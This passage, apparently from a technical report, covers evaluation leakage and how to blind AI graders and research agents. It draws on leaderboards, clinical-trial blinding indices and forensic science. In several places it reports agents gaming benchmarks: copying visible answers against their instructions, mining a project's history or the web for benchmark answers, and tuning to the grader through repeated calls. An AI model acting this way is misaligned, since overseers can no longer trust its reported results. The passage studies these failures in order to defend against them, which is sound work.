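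If a determined entrant makes 10,000 submissions instead of 100, the error they can create with exact scores grows about tenfold. The Ladder's error bound grows by about a quarter, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions. In a simulated attack, exact scores soon became badly inflated, but the Ladder's did not. Blum and Hardt also rescored a real contest of 1,785 submissions with the Ladder and got nearly the same ranking as the organisers. This shows that the Ladder did little harm, but the contest had too little overfitting to show whether it helped.

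A margin is difficult to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It requires an improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the differences between the new predictions and the earlier ones. This is a lenient significance test, and they describe it as a heuristic.

A team of agents can undermine the Ladder if the agents pool their scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Nine agents that share a forum resemble one entrant with nine accounts, so they should share one Ladder. The service should also return a single number. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that reporting the best result under several weightings of the test leaks more than reporting one overall best. Chen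 and colleagues' evaluator returned a result for each benchmark as well as the combined score, which helps an agent see what to fix but also makes it easier to overfit.

Hiding every score doesn't completely stop the leak. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* points out that a decision to keep or reject a new version of an agent also reveals something about the test. Neither defence would have stopped the April agents from counting maths answers, because that shortcut depends on the questions themselves.

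### Files, searches and stored results

Agents that fix software can find the answer in a project's history. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, caught agents searching the log of changes for later versions of the code. The task description can also reveal the answer. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined 199 bug reports from a benchmark and found the name or path of a correct file in 63 of them (31.7%).

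Naming a correct file is normal for bug reports, since 28.6% of a comparison set also did so. But reports that name the file can't be used to test whether a model can find it without being told. Removing every matched pair in which either report named the file left 101 of 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports were much shorter than the excluded ones (172 words against 328), so removing leaks can change what a test measures.

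Hidden labels can also leak through the grader's code. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), agents wrote signal-processing programs, sometimes with access to the code that scored the programs. Access raised their average score by 0.093 on the original test cases but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise. Most of the apparent improvement was specific to the test cases in the code. Each set-up had only three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

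Web search can lead an agent to a benchmark's answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity on public benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset with its answers from the website Hugging Face. One agent discarded its own calculation in favour of the answer it had found. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score. But the researchers counted copies on only one website, and answers may also appear in papers and blogs.

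*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) avoids this by building the final test data only after the agent has finished its search, so there is no file to find. But the test covers 2017 to 2025, and a model may know from training how the economy developed in those years. Questions from unpublished work offer better protection. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. However, each question needs an expert to grade the results and is safe only until the paper comes out.

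A label can also pass from one system to another through stored results. In *Prompting is not enough* (2026), a language model rated recordings of children's medical appointments using labelled examples from other patients. The researchers stored its ratings and used them to train a second model. For three of 19 patients, the labelled examples that influenced these training ratings included some from the patient reserved for testing. Each step looked correct on its own because the language model never received labels from the patient it was rating. The researchers left the affected results out of their main analysis.

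Agents' shared notes could leak labels in the same way, because one agent's discovery about a test set becomes available to all. But removing the notes may make the agents less effective. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect safety score with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, though this compares single runs, so the difference may be chance. A less drastic option is to let agents share methods but not individual predictions or test scores.

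Some leaks are easier to prevent when the test is built. *GroundEval* (2026) has a language model write test questions without knowing their answers, so the wording can't hint at them. A program then rejects any question that contains its answer, balances the kinds of case and shuffles the questions.

The table lists the main routes, with an example and a defence for each.

| Route | Example | Defence |
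|---|---|---|
| Names and metadata | Agents found later versions of the code in a project's history (NIST) | Delete the history, and search the task text for the answer |
| Features correlated with the label | The most common answer to a maths problem was often right (Wen and colleagues) | Balance the labels across visible features, or keep test items out of the agent's reach |
| Writing style | An agent sorted programs by the model that wrote them (Wen and colleagues) | Use equal numbers of correct and incorrect items from each writer |
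| Training memory | Agents recalled published findings about football referees (Bertran and colleagues) | Use questions from unpublished work |
| Web search | Search agents found benchmark answers on Hugging Face (Han and colleagues) | Cut off internet access, or create the test data afterwards |
| Shared notes between agents | Stored ratings passed on labels from test patients, as shared notes could (*Prompting is not enough*) | Record which data each stored result used, and keep test results out of shared notes |
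| Score feedback | An agent tuned its cut-offs with 128 calls to the grader (*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*) | Release scores through a Ladder or reusable holdout, and finish with a new dataset |

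## How to test whether blinding held

A developer can block every known leak and still miss one, as Wen and colleagues did when their agents kept finding new shortcuts, so it makes sense to test the blind itself. In clinical trials, patients, doctors or assessors guess whether each patient received the treatment or the control before anyone reveals the allocation. They can usually answer "don't know". If their guesses are no better than chance, the blind probably held.

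### Turning guesses into an index

The same test works for an AI grader. Suppose a developer has hidden the file names in the safety-training study. After the grading, the grader sees each transcript again in a new session and guesses whether it comes from before or after the training. With 200 transcripts in each arm, the answers might be:

| True arm | Guessed "after" | Guessed "before" | Unsure | Bang index |
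|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 120 (right) | 50 (wrong) | 30 | 0.35 |
| Before training | 100 (wrong) | 70 (right) | 30 | −0.15 |

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain the Bang index in the last column. Each arm has its own value:

*Bang index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers in that arm*

It runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. Here the values are (120 − 50) ÷ 200 = 0.35 and (70 − 100) ÷ 200 = −0.15. By a common rule of thumb, blinding held if the value is within 0.2 of zero, or within 0.3 by a looser standard. By either standard, the grader seems to recognise transcripts from after the training but not those from before it.

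A simpler explanation for the values 0.35 and −0.15 is that the grader leans strongly towards "after" whatever it reads, and can tell the arms apart slightly better than chance. It guessed "after" for 60% of the trained model's transcripts and 50% of the untrained model's. The lean alone would give equal and opposite values, such as 0.25 and −0.25, and the ability alone would give equal positive values, such as 0.10 and 0.10. Adding these pairs gives 0.35 and −0.15.

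Real information about the arm is a greater worry than a lean toward one guess, because bias in the estimated effect is often negligible when beliefs about the treatment don't depend on the arm, as Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note. Adding the two Bang values cancels the lean and leaves 0.20, which measures how far the guesses depend on the arm. With 200 transcripts per arm, the 95% interval for this sum runs from about 0.03 to 0.37, so the leak of information could be trivial or substantial.

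The developer can also estimate how much bias such a leak would cause. If the unsure answers split evenly between "before" and "after", the grader's guesses are "after" for 67.5% of one arm and 57.5% of the other, a gap of 10 points. Suppose a visible "after" label raises the pass rate by 6 points compared with a visible "before" label. If a guess has the same influence as a visible label, the leak adds about 0.6 points to the measured benefit of the training.

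Both patterns appear in *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*. The assessor's values were 0.48 in the active group and 0.46 in the sham group, so the assessor could often tell the groups apart. The participants' values were 0.46 and −0.44, because people in both groups tended to think they had received the real stimulation. The trial's report nevertheless describes the participants in the active group as unblinded, which shows how reading one arm alone can mislead. It also treats 0.48 as meaning that 48% of the assessor's guesses were right. If nobody answers "don't know", 0.48 means 74% right and 26% wrong.

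When most participants in both arms make the same guess about their treatment, their agreement can also hide a partial failure of blinding. *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device* reports on a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which most households in both arms believed they had a working filter. But the share who believed this was 98% among households with a working filter and 80% among those with a placebo.

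#### An index that rewards "don't know"

The older James index gives one number for the whole study. Let *D* be the share of unsure answers and *O* the share of wrong answers among the actual guesses. Let *E* be the share that would be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the arm. Then:

*James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × (O ÷ E − 1)] ÷ 2*

The index is 0 if every guess is right, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random and 1 if everyone is unsure. In the example, *D* is 60 ÷ 400 = 0.15, *O* is 150 ÷ 340 = 0.44 and *E* is 0.5. These values give an index of 0.525, just above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the grader passes.

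The passing score depends heavily on the unsure answers. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 15 of 100 people in each arm guess correctly, nobody guesses wrongly and the other 85 are unsure. The James index is 0.85, an easy pass, although every guess was right. The index also reaches a perfect 1 if everyone guesses wrongly, even though that takes as much information about the arms as guessing correctly.

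In one of the real trials that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyse, cardiologists were asked whether an initial interpretation came from an AI system or a sonographer, a technician who performs ultrasound scans. The James index was 0.68, but the cardiologists answered "don't know" 43% of the time. Without those answers, the index would have been 0.43, below the cut-off.

The share of unsure answers can depend on who asks. In a trial of a heart procedure, Petroff and colleagues found that 29% of patients at one hospital and 72% at another said they didn't know which group they were in. They recommend making everyone guess, then comparing the share who guess "treatment" in each group. Some patients may leave the question blank, but a developer can more easily require an AI grader to choose, and can ask it the same question many times.

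### A treatment that works can unblind a trial

Suppose the safety training cuts the share of harmful transcripts from 40% to 20%. A grader that sees no leaked label could guess "before" for every harmful transcript and "after" for every harmless one. It would be right about 160 of the 200 transcripts from after the training and 80 of the 200 from before it. The Bang values would be 0.60 and −0.20, and their sum of 0.40 would be twice as high as in the first example. The grader would fail the test only because the training worked and the grader recognized which transcripts were harmful.

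This is the main objection to testing blinding, and the people who write medicine's reporting rules accepted it. The 2001 version of the CONSORT guideline asked researchers to report how they had tested whether blinding succeeded. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, dropped the request because they found no empirical evidence supporting such tests and doubted their validity. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still leaves the test off the checklist. It points out that patients and doctors often know how the patient fared, so their guesses may reflect correct assumptions about the treatment. It asks researchers who run the test to report the results in full, with their limitations. It also asks researchers to report any known breach of the blind, and suggests that checks before a trial begins may help to prevent one.

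Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, argue that the guideline dropped the test too readily. They discuss a stroke trial cited by David Sackett, a leading critic of such tests. Doctors in the trial expected the drug sulfinpyrazone to work better than aspirin, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it. In fact, aspirin worked better. Sackett concluded that doctors' guesses about who is taking which drug reveal their hunches about the drugs, not whether blinding held. Webster and colleagues reply that even mistaken hunches can distort a trial if they differ between the arms, and that the test would reveal such a difference.

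They also cite a trial in which vitamin C seemed to help against colds. The vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebos sweet, so some patients worked out what they were taking. Vitamin C had no benefit among the patients who hadn't. The trial shows that a blind can fail, but it is weaker evidence that the failure caused the apparent benefit. If the vitamin did help, the patients who improved most may have been the most likely to guess that they were taking it, and excluding them would hide a real benefit.

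Webster and colleagues' second example has a similar weakness. A poorly blinded trial of zinc for colds found a benefit and a well-blinded one did not, but the two trials may have differed in other ways.

One proposed compromise is to ask people why they guessed as they did. A patient who noticed a dry mouth has recognised a side effect, while one who felt better may have noticed the treatment working. This is less promising for AI graders, whose explanations often leave out the cue that swayed them. It isn't fully reliable for patients either, since Petroff and colleagues found that some patients regarded their guesses as certain information.

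It is better to ask for guesses soon after treatment, as Petroff and colleagues recommend, because a leak would already show but the treatment would not have had time to work. A finished transcript has no early stage, but a developer can show the grader only parts of it. For example, the grader could guess the arm from just the metadata, the layout and the model's opening greeting, none of which shows whether the model complied with a dangerous request. If the grader still guesses well, the training's success can't be the reason.

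The guessing test is better at detecting failed blinding than at confirming that blinding held. Good guesses show that something in the material differs between the arms, and the developer then has to find out what. Poor guesses show only that the grader can't identify the arm when asked, within the test's margin of error. The arm may still have affected the grades, because information can influence a model's grades without showing up in its guesses.

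### Scrambling the evidence

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to find out how other language models work. In one task, the model under study has to complete a sentence like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the book to" with "Anna". Researchers had already published the circuit, the set of components that carry out this task. The agent received the list of components, ran experiments on each one and described its function. GPT-5 then checked whether these descriptions matched the published ones, which the agent was supposed to rediscover for itself.

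When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit, it recited the components by number and explained what each did. But during the analysis it never said that it recognised the task. Most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, and some did not match the published findings. A reader of the agent's logs could therefore reasonably have concluded that it was working blind.

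Asking the model to recite the hidden answer is therefore an easy first check. If it recites the answer correctly, it knows the answer, but it may not have used that knowledge in the analysis. Failing to recite it is weaker evidence, because a model may be able to guess what it can't recall. On a different circuit, Claude showed no sign of knowing the published findings but still guessed a similar mechanism without running any experiments.

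To see whether the agent had relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results:

*result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result*

The agent sees the true results at a noise level α of 0 and only shuffled ones at 1. If it were reciting the published answer from memory, adding noise should hardly change its accuracy. But its accuracy fell substantially at noise levels above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its success.

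At noise levels from 0.5 to 0.7, accuracy barely fell. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, but it may also have found the true pattern despite the noise. Suppose a component directs 80% of its attention to the right name and 5% to each of four other words. At a noise level of 0.5, with a different shuffle for each sentence, the right name would get 50% on average and the other words 12.5% each. An agent with no memory of the paper could spot that difference. At 0.9, the right name would get 26% and the other words 18.5% each, which would be much harder to tell apart in a few sentences.

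Repeating the test on an unpublished circuit could help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell at a much lower noise level on the unpublished circuit, memory would more likely explain the good results on the published one, though the new circuit might just be harder to read.

In general, a verdict that stays correct when the evidence is pure noise must come from something other than the evidence. If the verdict changes, the system is using the evidence, but memory may still help it when the evidence is good. For example, an agent that half remembers the answer may know which experiment to run or which of two interpretations to prefer.

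### Taking the evidence away

A developer can also remove the evidence entirely and see how often the system is still right. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that had to reproduce the numerical results of 20 published astrophysics papers. The researchers gave the agents each paper's data and its text with the results masked. The agents could write and run code in the main test, but in the baseline they had no such tools and had to give their best guess for every task.

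| Agent | Correct with tools | Correct without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 2.5% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% |

Ye and colleagues ran the baseline with and without extended reasoning, and the last column gives the higher of the two rates. They conclude that leakage is not a concern because all of these rates are below 9%. The rates are less reassuring when compared with the scores in the middle column, because o3 and o4-mini got more than half as many answers right without tools as with them. Some of these answers may have been informed guesses instead of memories, and the agents might have calculated the same answers correctly if they had been able to run code. But the score with tools is weak evidence that these two agents can do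 the research.

The baseline also isn't a strict upper limit on leakage, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that can't recall a number unaided may still recognise it among several it has calculated, and submit that one.

For a grader, the equivalent check is to delete the transcript and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the grader then gives higher marks to items from the "after" arm, the remaining text must contain a label. If the marks don't differ, that text probably doesn't reveal the arm, but the transcript still might. If an investigator makes a correct diagnosis without access to the target, the answer must have come from the briefing, memory or a lucky guess. Repeating the test with several targets makes luck a less likely explanation.

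#### Removing the mask

Ye and colleagues also tested agents with the results left visible in the papers. Some agents then scored at least 15 to 20% higher. If these are percentage points, a typical agent's score roughly doubled. Although their instructions forbade it, the agents copied the values instead of calculating them, often after several failed attempts.

A large gain like this shows that the agents will use the answer if they can see it, and that the mask had hidden at least some of it. A result with no gain would be harder to interpret, because the agents might be ignoring the visible answer or might already have had it from another source.

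### Swapping the labels

Swapping labels makes the label and the evidence point to different answers. In the circuit study, an experimenter could show the agent one component's results under another component's number. The agent would describe the first component's function if it relied on the results, and the second's if it relied on memory. This would be a clearer test than partial noise, which leaves some of the true pattern in place.

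To test a blinded grader, the developer swaps the "before" and "after" labels wherever they are stored, such as in folder names, spreadsheet columns and log files, but leaves the transcripts unchanged. The grader then marks everything again. If it can't see the labels, its marks should change no more than they would if the labels had not been swapped.

Suppose the trained model's transcripts show a gain of 6 points in the original run and 2 points when the labels are swapped. If the effects of the text and the label are additive, their sum is 6, and the text effect minus the label effect is 2. The text therefore accounts for 4 points and the label for 2, so a third of the apparent gain came from a label that was supposed to be hidden.

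Luo and colleagues' reversal of the test scores was a swap of this kind, applied to automated researchers.

A change in verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs is strong evidence that the labels reach the grader and affect its verdicts, because only the labels differ. If nothing changes, the grader may have seen the labels and ignored them, or it may never have seen them. For instance, swapping the names of Popov's uploaded files would have made no difference, because the software removed the names. A swap also tests only the labels that the developer thought to exchange, so it can't detect clues in the writing, which stay with the transcript.

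### Training a classifier to tell the arms apart

The developer can check whether the writing reveals a transcript's arm by training a separate classifier on transcripts labeled by arm, then testing it on new ones. Because this classifier has learned from the labels, it should usually tell the arms apart better than a grader that has not. Its accuracy is therefore a practical upper bound on how well the grader could infer the arm, though not a strict one, since a better classifier might find clues the first one missed.

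The accuracy also limits how different a grader's beliefs about the two arms can be. With equal numbers of transcripts in each arm, if the best possible classifier is right with probability *a*, then:

*largest possible gap in "after" guesses = 2a − 1*

If the best classifier were right only 52% of the time, the gap between arms in how often any grader guessed "after" could be at most 4 percentage points, apart from chance variation. If the best classifier were right 75% of the time, the gap could be as large as 50 points. The grader in the first example had a gap of 10 points after its unsure answers were split evenly, so in the 75% case it would be using only a small part of the information available.

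If Wen and colleagues had first trained a classifier to predict from writing style alone which programs were correct, they might have found that shortcut before their agents did.

Accuracy close to 50% is good evidence that the transcripts contain few usable clues, if the classifier is capable and has had enough examples. High accuracy proves that the clues exist, but not that the grader uses them. Successful safety training may also produce high accuracy, because it makes the arms differ in the way the grader should notice. The developer can therefore repeat the test on transcripts that human raters, who don't know the arm, have judged equally harmful. If the classifier still does well, it must be using something other than the harm ratings, such as a difference in length or formatting, which the developer can try to remove.

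### Using models that are older than the answer

If a model whose training ended before a paper appeared can reproduce the paper's findings as well as a newer model does, the result doesn't depend on training on the paper. If the older model does worse, that may be only because it is less capable.

Adding unpublished questions of similar difficulty helps separate the two. Suppose the newer model answers 80% of the published questions and 65% of the unpublished, while the older model answers 60% and 55%. The older model was trained before either set existed, so its 5-point drop suggests that the unpublished questions are slightly harder. The newer model drops 15 points, and the extra 10 may come from memory, although the unpublished questions could also be harder for the newer model in particular.

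This check is often impractical. The circuit that Claude recited dates from 2022, and no language model from before then could have run Haklay and colleagues' analysis. A stated cutoff date may also be misleading if the developer trained the model further after that date.

When no suitable older model exists, researchers can create new material. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that would do this, though it has not yet been run. A coding agent will receive a faulty AI system, such as one that controls traffic lights badly, and a tool meant to explain the system's behaviour. It must then repair the system without being told what is wrong. Before it gets access, a memory test will check whether it can name the fault from a description alone. Some of the faults will be new combinations that the agent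 can't have seen in training.

Rachum and colleagues also plan two comparisons. In one, the agent will have no explanation tool, which will show how much it can repair with its own knowledge and ordinary debugging. In the other, it will get a plain description of the fault, which will give a rough upper limit on its performance. An agent that comes close to this limit without the description may be good at finding faults, or it may have recognised a familiar one. If it does equally well on the new combinations, it probably didn't rely on recognition. If it does worse, memory may have helped with the familiar faults, but the combinations may also be harder to repair.

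## What graders and investigators lose when information is withheld

A developer who blinds a grader can easily remove too much. Without the article that a summary is based on, for example, the grader has to guess whether the summary is accurate. In most studies where AI graders did worse with less information, the researchers had withheld evidence. These studies show how much worse graders can do when a developer mistakes evidence for a label and removes it, but they don't show that hiding labels does harm.

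### Graders that cannot see the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) is the most detailed of these studies. Its "blind" graders lack evidence such as the source document or the user's instruction, and none of its experiments hid a model's name or study arm.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims, half of which a source document supported. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they left alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The graders scored from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but using it instead changed scores far less than supplying the document did, as we would expect from the data-processing limit.

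Graders without the source can be too strict as well as too lenient. When Gemini checked news summaries without seeing the article, it found 93% of the sentences with errors but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it found 84% of the sentences with errors and flagged 31% of the correct ones. The source helped much less in some other tasks. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. When Gemini checked translations from English into German and Russian, seeing the English text lowered the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

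A grader may not need the whole source. In a test on 166 answers, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text. A grader that saw only those sentences kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source, where recall is the share of real errors found. However, its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so it missed the target the researchers had set in advance. If the recall finding holds elsewhere, a developer who finds a label in one part of a source document could cut that part and lose little recall.

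The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and kept their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when they wrote them. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the expected direction. The gap between graders with and without the document is still well supported, because the scores come from human labels in public datasets and the gap appeared with all three graders. The news-summary figures are less secure because a small language model matched each complaint to a sentence, and no person checked the matches.

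#### When a model acts on the grader's complaints

Many systems pass a grader's complaints back to the model that wrote the answer, which then revises it. The same study ran one round of revision on three tasks and had automatic checks, not another grader, score the results:

| Feedback | Requirements of an instruction met | Factual questions right | Arithmetic problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
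| From a grader without the source or requirements | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a grader with them | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From a checker that knew what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, the uninformed grader's feedback led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed and break 331 they had already met. When the models were only told to revise, they met 98 missed requirements and broke 56 others. The grader had not seen the instruction, so it could mistake a requested feature, such as text entirely in capitals, for a fault.

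Few developers would hide the whole instruction from a grader, so a follow-up showed the grader the user's request and hid only the requirements on format, length and wording, as if they were in the system's standing instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8.0 percentage points, while just telling the models to revise the same responses raised it by 5.9 points.

Graders who saw the evidence did not always give useful feedback. The arithmetic score fell from 88% to 86% when Gemini was the informed grader, but scores rose on all three tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 was.

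### Reference answers are both evidence and label

A reference answer, the known good answer in some grading prompts, is evidence because a mismatch can expose a mistake. It is also an expected answer, and a grader may reject good work only because it differs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested Gemini with and without one on two tasks:

| What the grader saw besides the output | Balanced accuracy, news summaries | Balanced accuracy, questions with one right answer |
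|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the news summaries, adding a reference summary removed about three quarters of the benefit of having the article. With both texts, the grader flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had only the article and 85% when it had only the reference. It seems to have relied mainly on the reference. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts. If the reference covers a council's budget vote and the other summary also mentions the mayor's resignation, a grader that relies on the reference will call the resignation unsupported, even though the article reports it.

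The reference helped the grader on questions with one right answer, but less than the table suggests, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the grader can approve it by matching words. The share of wrong answers that the grader caught is the better comparison, and it was 88% with the reference and 85% with the source. Each result comes from one dataset and one grader, though three runs gave nearly the same figures.

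A grader can also supply its own expected answer. In another test on the single-answer questions, Gemini graded answers without seeing the source or the reference. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790 when the question was removed too. It wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. Seeing the question may have led Gemini to think of its own answer and reject any other, but this explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

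According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, while graders with only a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for graders that use reference answers, also has a prompt that leaves the reference out and gives the grader only a maths problem and a proposed solution, so developers can measure what the reference adds.

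*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies graders whose own knowledge interferes with their use of the reference. It defines an ideal grader as one that marks strictly by the reference. That standard is sensible if the reference is correct and complete, but a grader that meets it will repeat any mistake in the reference.

Warning a grader about an incomplete reference may only make it ignore the reference. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), graders used a record to help check whether documents were up to date. When the record had a gap, they missed faults that they had caught from the documents alone. When warned about the record, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these faults again, and Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed. But false alarms also returned to about the same level as without a record. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, and a fourth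 grader, Gemma, caught at most five of the 24 faults however the researchers presented the incomplete record.

### Doctors who read tests with the patient's history

Radiologists have argued since the 1960s about whether to read a scan before or after learning the patient's history. The history can be evidence, since it may explain a shadow on the lung or show where to look for a fracture. But it can also suggest a diagnosis that the radiologist then expects to find.

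In most studies, doctors interpreted tests more accurately when they had the patient's history. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers interpreted the same tests both ways. Clinical information improved accuracy overall and never reduced it significantly, although the gain was smaller with real histories than with invented ones. A later review, summarised in Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, found that histories improved performance in 15 of 22 studies, made no significant difference in six and reduced it in one.

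*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) describes two studies in which the information helped. In one, readers' accuracy on injured limbs rose from 72% to 80% when they knew exactly where it hurt. In the other, reports on children's X-rays gave the position of a feeding tube in 134 of 141 cases when the referring doctor had asked about it, but in only four of 13 when the doctor had not. An AI investigator may likewise overlook a behaviour that nobody has asked it to check.

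The same review includes evidence that clinical information can also mislead readers. With a suggestive history, readers found 84% of chest abnormalities, up from 38%, but all nine of their false positives were also abnormalities the history had suggested. In a study of CT scans, three of five reports became less accurate after the reader saw a referral containing wrong information. Castillo and colleagues gave the reviewed studies a median quality score of only 4 out of 9.

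#### Why higher accuracy can mislead

A reader who knows an earlier test result may repeat it instead of getting more from the new test. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) examined this problem in women with breast symptoms. Ultrasound readings seemed 4.6% more accurate when the reader could also see the patient's mammogram. But the doctor treating the patient has the mammogram too, so the researchers combined the mammogram result with both kinds of ultrasound reading, those made with and without the mammogram. The difference in accuracy was then much smaller.

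The same method would work for an AI grader. To test whether seeing a label makes grades more useful, a developer can compare informed grades with blind grades that a formula later combines with the label. If the combined grades are about as accurate as the informed ones, the grader gained little from seeing the label.

Higher agreement between graders can also mislead. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography*, Zontul, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had two rheumatologists grade X-rays of 64 patients, first without clinical information and three months later with it. Their agreement on the left joint rose from 0.61 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study had no independent measure of the correct grades, so we can't tell from it whether the doctors became more accurate or only shared the same expectation.

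#### AI systems that read X-rays

AI systems can rely on a patient's notes so heavily that the image hardly affects their answers. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays were normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with the image and the notes, 83% with the notes alone and 67% with the image alone. When the researchers substituted the notes of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%, close to the roughly 17% that a model ignoring the image would have scored. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% when they added up to five irrelevant reports, such as one on a knee X-ray.

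Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 240 chest X-rays with 12 possible answers. They added either reliable text or text that a radiologist had rewritten to suggest a wrong finding. Averaging their results over the ten models gives:

| Text added to the X-ray | Accuracy with reliable text | Accuracy with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
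| None | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 29.9% | 18.2% |
| Report on an earlier scan | 33.2% | 13.3% |
| Preliminary note on this scan | 66.2% | 9.3% |

The preliminary note helped most because it usually revealed the answer. The misleading version reversed 78.1% of the answers that models had got right from the image alone. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since guessing would be right 8.3% of the time, and a misleading note can easily change a guess.

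The reason for the scan is closer to ordinary evidence. It raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points when reliable and lowered it by about 5.5 when misleading, so including it would improve accuracy on average if it were reliable more than about 47% of the time. This may explain why studies that use real histories mostly find a benefit, while studies that plant false ones find harm. But the calculation covers only accuracy, and a model that copies a correct note hasn't independently checked it.

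### The dispute over context in forensic science

Forensic scientists have the same disagreement, and their mistakes can send innocent people to prison. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes laboratories that give fingerprint examiners the prints but no other details of the investigation. Critics of this practice argue that context makes examiners' decisions more accurate.

The case against withholding information is strongest when the task is to explain what happened, as in finding a cause of death. *Validation of malaria-attributed deaths using verbal autopsy studies* describes a comparison of needle samples with full autopsies in 264 deaths. When pathologists were also given the patient's clinical records, 30 more of the needle-sample diagnoses (11%) matched the full autopsy. Some of that agreement may come from the records themselves, because the pathologists who made the full-autopsy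 diagnoses had used them too. The records also changed 20 of the full-autopsy diagnoses. They may well have corrected mistakes, but the comparison can't prove that they did.

The case against context rests on experiments in which irrelevant facts changed examiners' conclusions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes one in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another, DNA analysts reached different opinions about a mixed sample if they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found such effects in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. This shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often it changes a verdict in real casework,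 where many comparisons are less ambiguous.

Thompson has also answered the claim about accuracy with a mathematical model. In the model, the chance of convicting an innocent person can increase greatly if irrelevant information leads an examiner to declare a match on even slightly weaker evidence. The size of the increase in practice depends on how far context shifts examiners' standards, which experiments have to measure.

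The two sides have partly different jobs in mind, explaining a death and giving a court independent evidence. An AI auditor may have both jobs, since a company wants it to find a fault and to provide independent evidence that the fault exists.

### Revealing information in stages

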